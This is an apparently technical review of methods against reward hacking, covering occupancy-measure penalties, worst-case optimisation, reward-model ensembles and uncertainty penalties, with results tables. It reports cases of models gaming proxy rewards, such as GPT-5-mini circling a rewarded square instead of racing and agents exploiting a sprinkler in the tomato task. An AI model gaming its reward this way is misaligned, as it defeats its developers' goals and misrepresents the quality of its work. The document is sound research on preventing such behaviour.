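Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later steps less weight, the occupancy measure is

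$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to 1. A policy's average reward is the sum over all states and actions of μ_π(s,a) times the reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward under any reward function.

In the file example, if all 100 steps count equally, the share of time after the deletion rises from 0.5% to 37%. If the policies behave identically once the file is gone, the KL between their actions, averaged over the episode, is only 0.023 nats, while the KL between their state distributions is 1.3 nats. If the proxy wrongly gives 1 point for every step without the file, cancelling the gain takes a β of about 16 with a penalty on actions, but only 0.28 with a penalty on state occupancy. The action penalty needs a larger β because the policy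 incurs it only until it deletes the file, but collects the reward at every step afterwards.

The gap is wider in longer tasks. If the task has 10,000 steps and both probabilities are a hundred times smaller, the policies spend about the same shares of their time without the file. But the average action KL is also a hundred times smaller, so β would have to be about 1,600. Summing the KL over the episode instead of averaging it makes no difference if the rewards are summed too.

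### A lower bound on the true reward

The theory behind the occupancy penalty relies on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, which requires the proxy reward to have a positive correlation c with the true reward under the reference policy's occupancy measure. This excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the negative of the true reward, but allows arbitrarily large errors in situations the reference policy never reaches. A learned reward model qualifies if it is accurate on the reference policy's behaviour. For example, if its mean squared error there is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 0.9.

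Let J be a policy's average true reward, σ the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy, and m the rise in average proxy reward, measured in the proxy's own standard deviations. The theorem is that

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1c\Big(m-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\Big).$$

Here χ² is the average ratio of the two occupancy measures, minus 1, without the factor of ½ from the previous section. The proof splits the standardised proxy into c times the standardised true reward and a remainder, which has variance 1 − c² under the reference policy. Changing a policy's occupancy measure can raise the average of the remainder by at most the square-root term. Any rise in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

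A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor 1/c, because a weaker correlation also increases the amount subtracted. For a χ² of 1, the bound is at most 0.27 standard deviations when c = 0.5, and 0.63 when c = 0.9.

The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the bound can't have a lower true reward than the reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never above zero. The bound is also uninformative for a policy that visits states or takes actions that the reference policy never does, because χ² is then infinite.

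Maximising the bound means maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − c²). In the three-response example, where each episode is a single action and c is about 0.57, the resulting policy gives the hack 5.7% of the time. The theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.44, and the policy's actual true reward is 0.655. However, a developer has to estimate c from data. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no hack. In that case, the two rewards match perfectly in the sample, so the estimate of c is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

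### Why a penalty on actions has no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no comparable guarantee exists for penalties on actions. Their result covers every f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function of the average divergence. For each such penalty and each correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy has a higher penalised score than the reference policy but a lower true reward.

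Their environment has four states. In two of them, the proxy reward equals the true reward and the agent's actions change nothing. These two states give the proxy its positive correlation with the true reward. In the third state the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1, and in the fourth these values are reversed. The agent can move from the third state to the fourth but never back. The reference policy makes this move with probability 1 − γ per step, and the new policy is twice as likely to make it.

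When γ is close to 1, both probabilities are tiny, so the penalty on actions is close to zero. But the new policy spends about a third more time in the fourth state, which raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward by a fixed amount. However strong the penalty is, it fails to prevent this when γ is close enough to 1.

The environment in this proof depends on the penalty, so a well-tuned action penalty might still work in a particular task. The theorem shows that a harmful policy scores better than the reference policy, but not that training would find it.

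### Estimating the ratio

A language model outputs the probability of each token, so a developer can calculate a penalty on its actions directly. The developer usually can't calculate how often a policy reaches a given state, because that also depends on the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of two policies' occupancy measures with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish between their behaviour. If it is trained perfectly on equal amounts of data from both policies, its output d(s,a) is the logarithm of that ratio.

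Their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish the two sets of records.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging e^d − 1 over the current policy's records.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²)e^d from the proxy reward for each state and action, and update the policy with PPO on the result.

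For a KL penalty on occupancy, step 4 subtracts λd instead. The exponential makes the chi-squared version unstable, and training crashed with numerical errors without a cap on the discriminator's contribution. A cap weakens the penalty at the largest ratios, where a chi-squared penalty should be most severe, but in practice making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect.

### Four simulated tasks

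Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four environments with known reward hacks:

- **Traffic:** The agent controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. An agent can raise the average by stopping on the slip road, which blocks the cars behind it and lets motorway traffic flow freely.
- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown rules in a simulated epidemic, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
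- **Glucose:** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes the actions very little but moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. When it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered, and the proxy rewards it accordingly.

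In the first three tasks, the reference policies imitated a standard driving model, a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies, and an established insulin controller, respectively. In the tomato task, the reference policy was trained on the true reward and took a random action 10% of the time. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with the standard deviation, for each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

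| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| KL on states | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
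| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

The glucose task gives the clearest evidence for occupancy penalties. Neither action penalty beat the reference policy at any of the 21 combinations of divergence and strength. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In traffic, the action penalties closed about 70% of the gap, so occupancy penalties had less room to improve on them. In the pandemic task, no penalty closed more than about a fifth of the gap.

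Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy usually mattered more than switching it from KL to chi-squared. Chi-squared did much better only in the tomato task, and KL did slightly better in the pandemic task. But a KL occupancy penalty is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors, because very rare visits to an extremely overrated state add almost nothing to the penalty.

These results are for the best penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. In the glucose task, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions beat the reference policy at only three of the seven strengths. At the highest strength it scored −113.3, far below the reference policy. The score could not fall that far if the penalty were exact and training found the best policy, so errors in the estimated ratios are a likely cause. In each environment, the most successful form of chi-squared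 occupancy penalty worked best with λ at 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, which could help with tuning.

### From chat to agents

For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the policy controls only its responses, and the ratio of occupancy measures equals the density ratio of the response. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared only action penalties in their language model experiment. They show that the two KL penalties are equivalent even if each token counts as a separate action, up to a constant factor that adjusting β can offset.

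They expect the occupancy KL to differ again from the sum of the token-level KLs when developers train agents over several turns of conversation or with tools, where the environment's replies are random. But random replies don't make the two differ if the state is the whole transcript. After the same transcript, a user's next message has the same probability under both policies, so it cancels out of the ratio. The two differ when the state is a coarser description that many transcripts share, such as the contents of a database. A developer who wants an occupancy penalty for a language-model agent therefore has to decide which features of the situation to include in the state.

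Some agent failures show up mainly in the whole course of behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of classic safety gridworlds without telling them the goal. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto a rewarded square and back instead of completing laps. Each move is normal on its own, and the problem is visible only in the constant returns to the same two squares. In the tomato task, it earned an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden true reward of 3.41. Reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models widened this gap. GPT-5-mini exploited the rewards without any training on the tasks, however, and an occupancy penalty that keeps a policy close to a model that already exploits the reward would preserve the exploit.

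Training on whole conversations can produce some of the same hacks as single-turn training. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model in conversations with simulated users, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on MindEval, an outside benchmark, improved and then declined. The policy learned tricks that also appeared in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once. A better reward for each reply may reduce such habits more than a penalty on the whole conversation would.

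### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition of a proxy but derive a tighter guarantee. They consider every reward function that has correlation c with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. In the notation above, the worst-case improvement is

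$$c\,m-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})-m^2}.$$

Subtracting m² matters because raising the proxy reward by m standard deviations requires a χ² of at least m², and the correlation already determines how that part of the change affects the true reward. Only the rest of the change can do unexpected harm. In the three-response example, the policy that maximises this formula gives the hack 4.8% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.714, the best that any chi-squared penalty achieved there. The formula still requires the developer to know c.

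Liu and colleagues compared this max-min method with ORPO in the same environments. They also retrained ORPO with many more discriminator updates, because they suspected that the original discriminator was undertrained. These are the true rewards, again with traffic here in its original units and glucose in thousands:

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
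| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, better-trained discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 |

Max-min did better than the original ORPO in the pandemic task, slightly better in the glucose task, and worse in the other two. Its advantage was much larger in the worst case. In traffic, under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation, the max-min policy scored 268 standard deviations below the reference policy, compared with about 19,600 for ORPO. This advantage is unsurprising because max-min optimises the worst case directly. The worst case was still negative in all four environments, so the method did not guarantee any improvement over the reference policy.

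Liu and colleagues chose the value of c with the best worst-case result, which does not require the true reward, whereas the ORPO results depend on tuning with the true reward. But performance depends heavily on c. In the tomato task, max-min earned 8.24 with c = 0.4 and 0.16 with c = 0.7.

Training the discriminator for longer halved the time that ORPO's traffic policy spent in states and actions the reference policy never visited, where the theorem doesn't apply. But it also lowered the policy's true reward, so making the penalty more accurate doesn't always help. Under the error bound that Liu and colleagues prove, halving the error in the estimated ratio can also take 16 times as much data.

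### When the best policy is further away than the hack

Any penalty on distance from the reference policy works poorly when good behaviour is further from that policy than the hack is. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy reward of 3, the hack scores 10 at a distance of 1, and the ideal policy scores 6 at a distance of 2. Without a penalty, the hack scores 4 points more than the ideal policy, and every increase in the penalty widens the gap.

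Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four gridworlds. For each of ten seeds, they trained a frozen policy in a version without the hack, a hacking policy on the proxy reward, and an ideal policy on the true reward. With the frozen policy as the reference, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank the ideal policy above both of the others. They did this for policies that favour high-valued actions smoothly (softmax) and for policies that take the best action except for 5% random moves (greedy). The table gives the percentage of seeds for which a suitable strength existed:

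| Policies | Occupancy penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

This test compares three fixed policies and does not train with ORPO. Even if a penalty cannot select the ideal policy, training with it might still find a fourth policy that is better than the reference, which is all that Laidlaw and colleagues aim for in their theory. Their success in the tomato task also depended on a reference policy that was already close to ideal. These results suggest that an occupancy penalty works well for refining a competent policy, but poorly when the reference policy is cautious and the desired behaviour is very different.

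Opryshko and colleagues propose screening the agent's experiences instead of penalising distance. When the reward for a new experience differs markedly from the prediction of the agent's learned reward model, the algorithm trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of future reward, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. If those estimates are within ε of the true return, the policy that results from accepting an experience is at most 2ε worse than the one that would have resulted from rejecting it.

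In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward, although training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. It needs no safe reference policy, but it needs initial data without hacks. With no such data in Box Moving, it did no better than ordinary training. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after training it on the clean data worked just as well, so much of the protection came from the data. The screening also fails if the reward model has already learned to value the wrong thing, such as collecting speed boosts in a race instead of finishing it.

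## What do ensembles and uncertainty penalties catch that KL misses?

A KL penalty applies to every change in the policy, while an ensemble can identify the changes whose reward is uncertain. If several reward models trained for the same task score a response differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Training can then discount those responses and leave the policy free to move towards others. This protects against errors that differ between reward models, but not against errors that all of them make.

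### Combining the scores

Suppose k reward models give a response y the scores r₁(y) to r_k(y). Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning these into one score:

$$\bar r(y)=\frac1k\sum_i r_i(y),\qquad \min_i r_i(y),\qquad \bar r(y)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i\big(r_i(y)-\bar r(y)\big)^2.$$

The first rule is to take the mean of the members' scores, which dilutes an error but doesn't remove it. If one of five members overrates a response by 10 points and the other four are accurate, the mean overrates it by 2. The second is to take the minimum, which overrates a response only if every member does. The third subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, so λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalised.

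Taking the minimum score or penalising variance also underrates good responses. If the members' scores for a response vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 points too low. An equal reduction for every response does no harm, because only differences between scores affect training. But responses on which the members disagree more than usual lose more, including good responses that are unusual.

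Taking the minimum can also fail when the members' scores are offset from one another. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't affect the fit, so one member's scores may all sit 10 points below the others'. The minimum is then just that member's score, and the other members have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to reward model training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

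A KL or chi-squared penalty cannot distinguish a brilliant but rare answer from a hack with the same proxy reward and reference probability, but an ensemble of reward models can if its members give the answer similar scores and the hack widely different ones.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, point out another weakness of KL. The KL penalty on a sampled response is close to zero or negative if the policy is no more likely than the reference policy to give it. So when the policy first samples a bad response that the reward model overrates, the KL penalty does little to stop training from reinforcing it. An uncertainty penalty depends on the response itself, so it applies in full from the first sample.

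### Pessimism as robust optimisation

The combination rules began as heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single worst-case problem. They describe the reward of a response by a probability distribution p, which could give equal weight to each member's score. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays η for each nat of KL divergence between them. The response's effective reward is what remains after the adversary has done its worst:

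$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

This is the KL-penalised training problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so its solution is again an exponential tilt, this time towards low rewards: Q is proportional to p(r)e^(−r/η). Substituting it gives

$$\tilde r=-\eta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big].$$

If the uncertainty is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/η + σ²/2η²), and therefore

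$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}.$$

That is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2η). When η is very large, the adversary leaves the weights essentially unchanged, so the effective reward is the mean. As η approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a penalty. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation, which averages over the possible rewards without assuming an adversary, gives μ + σ²/(2η), so uncertainty raises the effective reward. The penalty is justified because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, and assuming an adversary is a way to prepare for that.

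They suggest setting η equal to the β of the KL penalty, which would leave no λ to tune. However, Coste and colleagues got PPO to work with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, whereas the default for that β would be λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues note that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for a badly calibrated variance, and they also allow η to differ from β. With five ensemble members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

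The normal formula also becomes inaccurate when η is small. Suppose four members score a response at 5 and one scores it at −5, so the mean is 3 and the variance is 16. At η = 0.5 the formula gives −13, far below any member's score, while the exact expression gives −4.2.

### One dissenting member

These are also convenient scores for the hack in the three-response example. Let all five members agree that the ordinary answer is worth 0 and the good answer 1, and let one of them give the hack its true reward of −5 while the other four give it 5. The table shows the true reward of the KL-optimal policy at three penalty strengths:

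| Ensemble | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member dissents, mean | 0.14 | −0.63 | −5.00 |
| One member dissents, minimum | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| No member dissents, any rule | −0.36 | −4.62 | −5.00 |

Under the minimum rule, the hack has the lowest score of the three responses, so weakening the KL penalty only helps. The policy approaches a true reward of 1, the highest possible, compared with at most 0.108 for a KL penalty alone and 0.714 for a chi-squared penalty. The variance penalty also ranks the hack below the good answer if λ is above 0.125. Taking the mean lowers the hack's score from 5 to 3, which is still the highest of the three, and the best true reward at any β is about 0.15.

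If all five ensemble members score the hack at 5, the mean and the minimum are both 5 and the variance is zero, so the ensemble behaves like a single reward model.

A low score from one ensemble member is enough to catch a hack here, but optimisation searches through many possible hacks. If there were 1,000 of them, and each had an independent probability of one half of getting too high a score from each of the five members, about 31 would get too high a score from all five, and a policy trained hard enough could find one of those.

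### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at least that much. For most experiments, they trained five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same Pythia language model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

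In best-of-n experiments with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, noisy labels eventually caused the gold score to fall when the ensemble's rewards were averaged, but not when the minimum was used or variance was penalised. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model with noisy labels, and up to about 30% higher with clean labels.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. When Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 PPO steps with no KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL weight had to be 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

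The variance penalty worked by limiting how far the policy moved towards responses that the ensemble members scored differently. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Ensembles of four or five members did better than ensembles of three, and ensembles still clearly helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

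### Different pretraining, shared hacks

Reward models that start from the same pretrained network may make the same mistakes. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues took five separately pretrained T5 language models and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

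The table shows how often the response chosen by best-of-n beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. The reward models have 3 billion parameters, and the ensembles use the mean of five:

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% | 80.5% |
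| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The scores these models gave each other's choices suggest why pretraining matters. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with different pretraining gave the same summaries an average of 2.35, and models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared about half of the apparent overrating.

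Reinforcement learning still led to overoptimisation, especially with the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters. When Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 on the dialogue task, the evaluator's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the fine-tuning ensemble, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretraining ensemble. With the largest reward models, the same change raised the score in all three cases.

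Even the pretraining ensemble did not remove the hacks that all its members rewarded, such as answering in lists more often and doubling the length of summaries. A third task rewarded summaries judged to be factually consistent with their source. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Ensembles made little difference on this task, perhaps because every member rewards this simple strategy.

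Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by how ensembles behave away from their training data. The members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, where the data don't determine the answer, but far from the data they may all extrapolate in the same way. For example, the preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and every member learned to reward much longer summaries.

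### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles effectively solve overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only reduce it. Much of the difference probably comes from the labels. Coste and colleagues used labels from a reward model, with random noise. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any style, so they don't cause all the ensemble's members to overrate lists or long answers. Human preferences do favour some styles, and every member learns these patterns.

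The results also depend on how each study detected overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues looked for a fall in the gold score, so they could not detect a flaw that the gold model shares with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the text for changes in style and used a second evaluator that was not trained on the preference data.

The studies also differ on the mean, which was the weakest rule for Coste and colleagues when labels were noisy but usually the best or close to it for Eisenstein and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum generally inferior, though conservative rules did slightly better with their smaller reward models on summaries. This suggests that the minimum and the variance penalty are most useful when the individual members are noisy. Both studies found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and that combining an ensemble with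 a KL penalty worked better than using either alone.

### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose each of J reward models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the ensemble's average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If each ensemble member's error has variance σ² = 1 and any two members' errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging five members leaves an error variance of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Adding more members can lower this only towards 0.5. Averaging five members therefore reduces variance as much as averaging 1.67 independent reward models would, and no ensemble with this correlation can do better than two independent models.

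*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that disagreement between ensemble members measures the part of the error that averaging removes. If the members have no constant offsets, the expected variance of their scores for a response is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, or 0.4 in this example. The other 0.6 remains after averaging. A response can therefore have little disagreement and a large error if all the members make the same error.

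The scores alone cannot reveal the part of the error that all members of an ensemble share. Suppose all five members give a response a score of 3. The response may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and all five may overrate it by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, and Afrin and Shihab's proof extends this argument to any shared error. Detecting shared error requires outside information, such as human judgements of the responses or a program that checks answers.

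They also calculate how much a search can exploit the remaining error. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of K responses, and the average error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen response is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset. This bound depends only on the product of v and log K, so it is the same for a search through 1,000 responses with the five-member ensemble above as for a search through 1,000^0.6 ≈ 63 responses with one member.

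In a test with real reward models from several families, Afrin and Shihab found that four ensemble members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. This estimate may be too pessimistic because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks exactly like an error that all the members share. Two outside measures of quality with independent errors would solve this problem, but these are hard to find. On open-ended prompts, the scores of two judges that Afrin and Shihab tried had a correlation of −0.21.

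Another test used problems whose answers a program could check. Five reward models chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, written by a very small language model that solved only about 3% of them. The mean rule picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, the minimum and a variance-type penalty for 10.8% each, and the best single model for 7.5%. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. None of the five alternatives to the mean, including rules that weight members by their estimated error correlations, differed reliably from it. Ensembles of five beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

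### Making ensembles cheaper

A full ensemble needs several large reward models in memory, and each must score every sampled response. Sharing most of the network between members can reduce the memory and computation needed. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three linear output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. Judged by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this did about as well as three separate reward models, and much better than a single one under long PPO training.

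Output layers that share a network can only disagree about how to weight the same features, so this design should be especially prone to shared errors. As Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge, an earlier study by Gleave and Irving found that disagreement between such layers was only weakly related to their error. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the task, since Gleave and Irving studied summaries and Ahmed's team used more varied instructions.

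Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members of an ensemble share one frozen network, with small additional matrices trained for each member. Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA members were too alike. As the policy moved away from its starting point, their disagreement quickly rose to a high level and stayed there, so it could not separate good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. They therefore trained the reward model with an added term that pushes the members' matrices to point in different directions. With Llama 2 7B, five such members added 1.25% as many trainable parameters as the full model, and they predicted human preferences correctly 72.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model.

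Optimising the mean score of these diverse members still overoptimised a 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation model. When Zhai and colleagues also subtracted the standard deviation of the scores, the overoptimisation disappeared and the gold score rose. But the proxy reward was lower, and they warn that the penalty can also discourage good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

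Weight averaging needs even less compute for scoring. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. But as Hahami and colleagues point out, the merged model gives only one score for each response, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

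Ensembles miss shared errors far from the data because they measure disagreement, and distance from the data only indirectly. Other methods measure the distance itself. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the reward model's last layer, which represents each response as a list of numbers e, called an embedding. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The uncertainty of a score is

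$$u(y)=b\sqrt{e(y)^{\top}M^{-1}e(y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}e_i e_i^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over all responses in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant and b sets the overall scale. The matrix M records how often the data point in each direction. With λ = 1 and embeddings of length 1, a response in a direction shared by 10,000 training responses, with none in any other direction, has an uncertainty of 0.01b. For a direction that never appears in the data, it is b. The formula needs only one reward model and very little computation. Its justification as a bound on the true error assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real models it is a heuristic.

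Subtracting u(y) from every score would assume the worst about each response separately. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the single set of reward weights, within the plausible range, that is worst for the policy as a whole. Their method, AdvPO, compares the policy's responses with a set of acceptable reference responses. If g is the difference between the average embeddings of the two sets, the penalty on the policy's average reward is

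$$b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}.$$

Penalising the average over responses is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. If two responses differ from the reference responses in opposite directions, any error in the weights that makes one score too high will make the other score too low. These errors cancel in the average, so they don't add to the penalty.

In tests with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies, the uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores grew, and AdvPO prevented the fall in gold score that occurred with PPO. Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and used a combination of GPT-4 and human judgements to compare the resulting models. AdvPO beat PPO in 31% of dialogue comparisons and lost 20%, with the rest tied. On summaries it won 75% and lost 18%, and it also beat two ensemble methods on both tasks. Part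 of the gain on summaries came from having good reference responses, since AdvPO's lead shrank to 55% against 39% when PPO used the same ones.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use prediction error to measure how unfamiliar a response is. They sample ordinary responses from the language model and train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for them. The network predicts well for responses similar to these and badly for others. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward. The name contrasts with curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that does the reverse by rewarding an agent for finding situations it cannot predict.

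Yu and colleagues tested caution with best-of-n on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then also applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and to a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows accuracy when choosing among 512 responses:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
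|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

Caution clearly reduced reward hacking on all three tests. But on GSM8K, nearly all of the improvement remained when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward and picked the response with the lowest prediction error. On the other two tests, this selection rule did better than correcting the reward. So the method worked mainly by choosing typical responses, which is sensible when typical answers are often right. It would work less well where the best response is unusual, which is also the main drawback of a KL penalty.

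However, when Yu and colleagues made the small network predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 responses never exceeded 74.9%. The reward model's features apparently capture differences between responses that are relevant to its errors.

Neither AdvPO nor caution can detect a bias in the data. If annotators consistently overrate confident answers, and the data include many of them, a confident wrong answer will look familiar and its score will seem reliable.

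### Putting the disagreement into the policy

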